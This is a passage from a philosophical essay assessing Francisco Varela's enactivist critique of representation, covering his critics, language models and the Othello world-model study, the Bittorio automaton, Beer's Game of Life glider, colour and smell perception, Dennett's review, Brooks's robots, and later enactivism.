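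Two articles in the Spanish philosophy journal *Contrastes* defend representation against Varela. Martínez-Freire starts from Varela's distinction between a weak and a strong sense of the term. In the weak sense, to represent something is just to take it to be a certain way, as a map does with terrain. In the strong sense, a creature acts by means of inner states that recover the features of a world that already existed. Varela accepts the weak sense and rejects the strong one. Martínez-Freire answers that the two can't be separated, because there is no representation without interpretation. He also cites Smolensky's definition of a network's representation as a mapping from patterns of activity to elements of the problem, and concludes that connectionism was never an alternative to the view of the mind as an information processor.

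Vélez (2008), in *El problema de la representación en la filosofía cognitiva*, agrees and adds that Varela attacks an outdated idea, that a representation resembles its object as a copy does. This copy theory can't explain how people can misperceive things or think about Pegasus, and defenders of representation don't need it. Vélez prefers Clark's proposal that the brain uses partial representations, each suited to some action, instead of a complete inner model.

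Both are right that giving up symbols does not mean giving up representation, but Varela says so too. He asks where the meaning comes from, and the defence is weaker on that question. Martínez-Freire says that something represents an object *for an agent* if the agent takes account of the object because of it. This definition is sensible, but it assumes an agent to whom objects matter, and Varela wanted to know what makes something an agent of that kind.

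### Language models

Today's language models are much larger networks than NetTalk, but engineers still train them by backpropagation. The model first learns to predict the next piece of a text that people have written. Later, engineers strengthen whatever produced answers that human raters preferred or that passed an automatic test.

Such networks can now do some of the hardest symbolic work. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, an Anthropic language model. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified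 it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The claim that networks are unfit for systematic reasoning is no longer plausible. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that a network capable of such reasoning must have come to implement a symbolic system, and nobody understands the inside of these models well enough to rule that out. The result, which a conventional symbolic program checked, fits Varela's view of symbols as regularities in a network's behaviour, although he might have been surprised by how exact those regularities can be.

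The proof has little bearing on Varela's complaint about pregiven worlds. Mathematics in Lean is like chess in that the rules are fixed in advance, and a proof either passes or fails. Ordinary conversation has no such fixed rules or clear test, but language models also cope with questions like the one about water in the refrigerator. They learned the background knowledge for this from text, as driverless cars did from human driving.

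A smaller experiment bears more directly on the origin of meaning. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it that there was a board. It learned to make legal moves almost without error, and the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model's next moves suited the altered board. Neel Nanda and others then found that the activity is easiest to interpret if the discs are labelled "mine" and "the opponent's" rather than black and white.

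Li's team chose the game and the training data, but they did not decide what any internal state would stand for. The states came to track the board because that helped to predict moves. So the third step of Varela's argument can be true of a network, in that outsiders set its task, even when its states have content that no outsider assigned.

Enactivists reply that this is content without anyone for whom it matters. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argued that a language model is not an agent because its own activity does not produce or maintain it, it does not generate its own goals, and it is not, or only partly, the source of its interactions, since it waits for a prompt. They call it "a library-that-talks". The point about prompts has weakened since then, as models now work for hours on their own and start some actions unasked. The other two points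 largely hold. In the later stages of training, a model's own attempts do change its connections, but people decide which attempts count as good. In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth made a related argument that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. Consciousness is a further question, however, because many philosophers think a state could mean something to a system without any experience accompanying it.

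Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give the best opposing answer in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They hold that an inner state is about something in the world if it exists because carrying information about that thing proved useful. By the same principle, a heart's function is to pump blood. When people reward a model for true answers, they select states that track the facts, and those states can then be right or wrong whether or not anyone interprets them. Like Varela, they think meaning depends on history.

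If they are right, which the Othello model makes easier to believe, connectionism has at least part of the explanation that Varela said it lacked. It can explain how a network's state comes to be about a disc on a board, but not why losing the game should matter to the network, and so far there is no sign that it does. Whether losing could ever matter to a network depends on the reasons for tying meaning to life, which are part of Varela's own proposal.

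## Enaction: Varela's alternative and its critics

Varela ties meaning to life through operational closure and structural coupling. A system has operational closure if its processes depend on and produce one another, so that a list of inputs and outputs can't define it. In a living cell, for example, each process needs the others. A thermostat has feedback but no closure, because its sensor does not build its switch and neither part would decay if the room froze. A system with closure still interacts with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and gets rid of waste.

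In structural coupling, the effect of an outside event depends on the system's own structure. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, use the example of bacteria that swim towards sucrose. The sugar has the same chemistry whether or not any bacteria are nearby, but it is food only for something whose metabolism can use it. Varela's proposal generalizes this to any closed system. As the system keeps itself going, some of its surroundings come to matter to it, and those make up its world.

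*The Embodied Mind* places enaction between what it calls the chicken and egg positions. The chicken position is that the mind has to recover a pregiven world. The egg position is that the mind comes first and projects a world from its own internal laws. The book rejects both and holds that creature and world specify each other. This could mean that a creature's make-up determines which features of its surroundings matter to it, which hardly anyone disputes. It could also mean that the features themselves don't exist independently of the creature, which is much harder to accept, because a chemist can describe sucrose without mentioning bacteria. Varela sometimes leaned towards the stronger reading. Thompson (2011) quotes an early paper in which Varela wrote that order is order "relative to somebody or some being who takes such a stance".

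### Bittorio

Varela found that people accepted closure fairly easily but thought it mysterious that coupling could produce meaning. So he built the simplest example he could, and described it in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation* (1988). It uses the ring of eighty on-off cells that he also used to illustrate emergence. All the cells update at once, and each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its neighbours. The ring has no input or output, and Varela counts this as its closure. He then drops the ring into a random mixture of 0s and 1s. When a digit meets a cell, it replaces the cell's state. Varela called the ring, coupled to its surroundings in this way, Bittorio.

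Under some rules the ring becomes uniform or disordered, and a hit leaves no visible trace. Under others it settles into a pattern that a hit can change permanently. With one such rule, a single hit moves the ring to a different stable pattern and a second hit on the same cell moves it back, so only an odd number of hits makes a lasting difference. With another rule, 01101110, it takes two successive hits on the same cell to make a lasting difference.

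The online transcription of the chapter prints the first rule as 1001000, one digit short of the eight that the notation needs, but a rule that behaves as Varela describes is easy to find. Suppose an off cell always stays off, and an on cell stays on only if its two neighbours match. Take a settled stretch of the ring that reads 0 1 0 0 0 1 0. If a 1 hits the middle cell, the stretch becomes 0 1 0 1 0 1 0, which lasts because every on cell still has two off neighbours. If a 0 then hits the same cell, the old pattern returns, so the ring is altered after three such changes but not after four.

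Nobody programmed Bittorio to tell odd from even. Varela concludes that it selects what is relevant to it from a random world, and that this is a minimal form of interpretation. (He and his co-authors added in 1991 that they were not suggesting that Bittorio experiences a world.)

Varela is right about the programming, but his conclusion is much too strong. A lamp with a push button also ends up changed after an odd number of presses, yet odd numbers have no meaning for the lamp. Nor is "odd" the only accurate description. Under the rule worked through above, the cell keeps the last digit that hit it. Saying that it has changed an odd number of times is the same as saying that this digit differs from the one it started with. Nothing in the ring favours either description, so the observer chooses between them. Varela comes close to conceding this when he writes that the world of relevance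 "becomes apparent to an observer".

The example also depends little on closure. Varela notes that hits have only local effects under the second rule, so the ring would presumably respond the same way if someone cut it open far from the hit. And hits can't destroy the ring. Its cells set one another's states but don't produce one another, and after any number of hits there are still eighty cells following the same rule.

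In 2017 Xabier Barandiaran, himself an enactivist, argued that closure and coupling are separate in Bittorio. Enactivists hold that experience depends on a loop of sensing and moving, but Bittorio's closure is complete before it meets any outside digit, and nothing the ring does affects which digit arrives next. Barandiaran proposed looking for closure in habits instead, since a habit lasts only as long as the animal keeps acting it out in a suitable environment.

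*The Embodied Mind* cites better evidence that action matters to perception. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported on pairs of kittens raised in the dark except for sessions in a lit apparatus. In each pair, one kitten walked and pulled the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. The passengers later failed to put out their paws as a surface approached, and did not avoid a steep drop. Kittens evidently need to move to learn to use their eyes, although they may learn by calibrating an internal map.

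### A glider that can be destroyed

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, reworked Varela's example using a system that, unlike Bittorio, can be destroyed. The Game of Life is a grid in which an on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five on cells that re-forms one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. No cell belongs to it for long, but the on cells at one step bring about those at the next, which is closer to self-production than anything in Bittorio.

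In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer divided the disturbances a glider can meet into those that destroy it and those it survives. In *Bittorio revisited*, he added the half of the loop that Varela had left out, in which the glider changes the cells around it and these changes constrain what can happen to it next.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul calculated what share of possible surroundings lets a glider survive the next step. They counted every possible arrangement of a patch of 78 cells, large enough for a glider and two layers of surroundings. Of the arrangements with a glider in the middle, only about one in 800 lets it survive.

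Enactivists call a system precarious if its processes would run down without one another's support. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to separate three kinds of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. A glider can't steer away from danger, because it is insensitive to the outer layer of cells that helps determine whether it will survive. The limits of its survival depend partly on the observer. Beer and colleagues count a glider as gone if anything disrupts its organization, and they point out that the limits would move if they allowed it to re-form immediately.

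Nobody thinks a draught means anything to a candle flame, even though it can put the flame out. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore proposed a further condition for meaning, called adaptivity, which requires a system to register that it is approaching its limits and act to stay within them. Bacteria meet this condition when they swim towards sugar and away from harmful chemicals. *Living systems* objects that even adaptivity doesn't justify enactivists' talk of purposes. Maturana's stricter followers accept the same facts about organisms and their environments without attributing any purposes to the organisms.

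The objection is sound for the models, because a complete account of what happens to a bacterium without sugar need not include the claim that this is bad for it. But precariousness provides a standard that Bittorio lacks. Running out of sugar kills the bacterium however anyone describes the event, while "odd" was only one of several descriptions.

### Colour

Varela's main biological example is colour. Every surface has a reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. The human visual system compares signals from three kinds of cone cell in the eye, and this produces two opposed pairs of colours, red against green and blue against yellow. That is why orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while nothing ordinarily looks reddish green. Varela and colleagues point out that reflectances have no such opposites and do not divide into pure and mixed ones. Surfaces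 with quite different reflectances can also look identical. Many birds have four kinds of cone and bees see ultraviolet, so they group the same surfaces differently.

An objectivist can reply that the purpose of colour vision is to recover reflectance, which would explain why a banana looks yellow both at noon and under a lamp. Varela and his co-authors answer that people also see colour in the sky and in afterimages, where there is no surface. They add that colour vision helps animals track changing conditions, such as the weather and the time of day. What counts as one surface, with one boundary, also depends partly on who is looking.

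Varela and his colleagues also use Oliver Sacks and Robert Wasserman's case of a painter who lost all colour vision after a car accident. Food disgusted him, he could no longer enjoy music, and he gradually came to prefer the night. They take this to show that a change in the brain brings forth a different perceived world. The injury certainly changed his experience, but tomatoes still reflected light as before, and he knew that he had lost something.

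Colour depends on the perceiver, but this does not get rid of representation. Whether a mushroom is poisonous also depends on who eats it, yet it is poisonous to people before anyone has tried it, and a person can be wrong about it. Similarly, someone who buys navy socks under a shop's lights, thinking they are black, has made a mistake about colour. The example of colour defeats the idea that colours are in the world exactly as people see them, but many representationalists had already given up that idea.

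### Smell

The work on smell is a stronger challenge because it made the neuroscientist Walter Freeman change his mind. He placed a grid of 64 electrodes on the olfactory bulb of rabbits, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. He trained thirsty rabbits to lick for water after one odour and only sniff at another. Each inhalation set off a burst of electrical waves with the same shape at every electrode but different heights. The map of these heights differed between learned odours, and Freeman at first thought each map represented an odour.

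When rabbits that had learned the smell of sawdust went on to learn the smell of banana, their map for sawdust changed. The maps also changed when Freeman switched which odour brought a reward. If a map represented sawdust, it should have stayed the same as long as the sawdust did, so Freeman and Skarda retracted the word "representation" in their 1985 article. They argued instead that the maps reflected the significance of an odour for a particular animal with a particular history.

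Later recordings support the observation better than the retraction. In 2021 Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues reported that the cells that respond to an odour in the olfactory cortex of mice change almost completely over about a month. They called this "representational drift", keeping the word "representation" that Freeman and Skarda had dropped. Changing cells could still represent an odour if the brain updated how it reads them, but whether it does so is an open question. At the entrance to the bulb, each type of receptor sends its signals to fixed spots, so at least that stage keeps track of the molecule fairly reliably. Freeman's electrodes, which picked up the summed activity of many cells, could easily have missed this.

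### Dennett's review and Brooks's robots

Dennett had few objections to the examples. His own account of colour was close to that in *The Embodied Mind*, and he had worked with Thompson while both were finishing their books. But in his 1993 review Dennett called himself an "ardent reformer" and said he was not convinced by the case for a revolution.

Dennett's main argument is about degree. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, on whom Varela and colleagues rely, stressed that organisms help to make their own environment. Living things produced the oxygen in the air, for instance. Dennett agrees, but points out that a biologist can usually treat the air as a constant, because what one animal does hardly affects it. Colours and colour vision evolved together, yet looking at an object doesn't change its colour. He asks whether accepting the philosophical correction makes much difference to researchers'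 work.

It probably doesn't for air and colour. The influence may run mostly one way even over evolutionary time. Lars Chittka argued in 1996 that bees' colour receptors are older than flowers, and that flowers therefore adapted to bees' eyes. Dennett's argument is weaker for a conversation or a wrestling match, where each person's actions change what the other perceives within a second. Knowing that something is constant also doesn't explain why it matters to the animal, though biologists can study why it matters without giving up the idea of a pregiven world.

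The dispute over representation is easier to test. Varela and his co-authors offered Rodney Brooks's robots as a practical example of their approach. Brooks built them in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors without a central model of the room. Dennett admired this work but predicted that beyond the simplest creatures "something awfully like representation is going to have to creep in".

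Around 1990, in Brooks's own laboratory, his student Maja Matarić had already built Toto, a robot that stored the landmarks it passed and used them to find its way back. A company that Brooks co-founded later made the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The first models, from 2002, cleaned a room by bumping around it without a map. In 2015 the company added a camera and a map so that the robot could keep track of where it had been. A robot can clean a floor without representing the room, but it cleans more efficiently with a representation.

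### Thinking about what is absent

Imagination, memory and planning are harder for enactivists to explain than a task like vacuuming, because the thing a person is thinking about is not there to interact with. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry" in 1994. Kiverstein and Rietveld reject the reply that enaction covers only simple perception and movement. They hold that higher thought develops gradually out of simpler activity, and that our ancestors never needed internal representations.

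Kiverstein and Rietveld begin with the bacterium, which responds to something slightly beyond its present position when it follows a trail of sugar. More complex animals have purposes beyond staying alive. A chess player in perfect health can fail at chess, so survival can't be the only standard for judging what an animal does. Varela later described such purposes in terms of "micro-identities", each a readiness to act in a familiar situation such as a family dinner. Kiverstein and Rietveld add the idea of affordances, the possibilities for action that a place offers to someone with the right skills. Someone entering a library silences her phone before she reaches the reading room, and an expert ice climber prepares for the whole route as well as the next hold. On their account, planning is this kind of skilled responsiveness extended over a longer time.

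This is plausible for the climber, who has the ice in front of her. It is much less plausible for another of their examples, a person who remembers the walls of a childhood home as blue when they were green. The house is not there to guide the memory, and the memory is wrong. It therefore seems to fit their own definition of a representation, a state that stands in for something absent and can be incorrect. They present their proposal as a framework that does not yet address every part of the problem.

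Recordings from rats make the difficulty worse. Certain cells in the hippocampus fire when a rat is in a particular place. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found that, before a rat set off for a remembered feeding spot, these cells often fired in a sequence that traced the path it was about to take. This activity is probably preparation for action, as an enactivist can say, but it also corresponds to places the rat has not yet reached, and it is hard to explain how it helps the rat without mentioning those places.

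### Enactivism after Varela's survey

Later researchers combined the ideas in *The Embodied Mind* in different ways, and Dave Ward and colleagues describe the result as several overlapping enactivisms whose relations are often unclear. Thompson and Di Paolo kept life at the centre. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued in 2001 that seeing consists in practical knowledge of how sensations change as one moves, a theory that doesn't require a self-producing organism. *Sensorimotor subjectivity* objects that this kind of account pays too little attention to the autonomous self that has the experience. In 2013, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin denied that basic perception and action involve content that can be true or false, but accepted that people acquire such content with language. This makes human planning easier to explain, though it doesn't help with the case of the rats, and it gives up the unbroken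 continuity that Kiverstein and Rietveld defend.

Varela himself moved towards the study of experience, and in 1996 he proposed neurophenomenology. In this method, people learn to observe and describe their own experience carefully, and researchers use the descriptions and brain recordings to refine each other. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, connects this programme with Varela's earlier biology. Varela was already interested in experience in *The Embodied Mind*, which discusses meditation at length. Thompson (2017) says that he and his co-authors always intended "enaction" to link cognitive science with lived experience, and Sebastjan Vörös and Michel Bitbol complain in *Enacting Enaction* (2017) that later enactivists have lost much of this wider purpose.

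From 1996, Varela had a method that others could try. With Antoine Lutz and colleagues, he asked four people to watch for a three-dimensional shape to emerge from a pattern of dots, and to report how ready they had felt just beforehand. When they had felt ready, they responded faster, and the electrical activity of their brains showed different patterns of synchrony. The results, published in 2002 after Varela's death, suggest that reports from trained participants can help explain variation that experimenters would otherwise average away as noise. A cognitivist could use the method just as well, because it does not depend on whether the mind represents a world or brings one forth.
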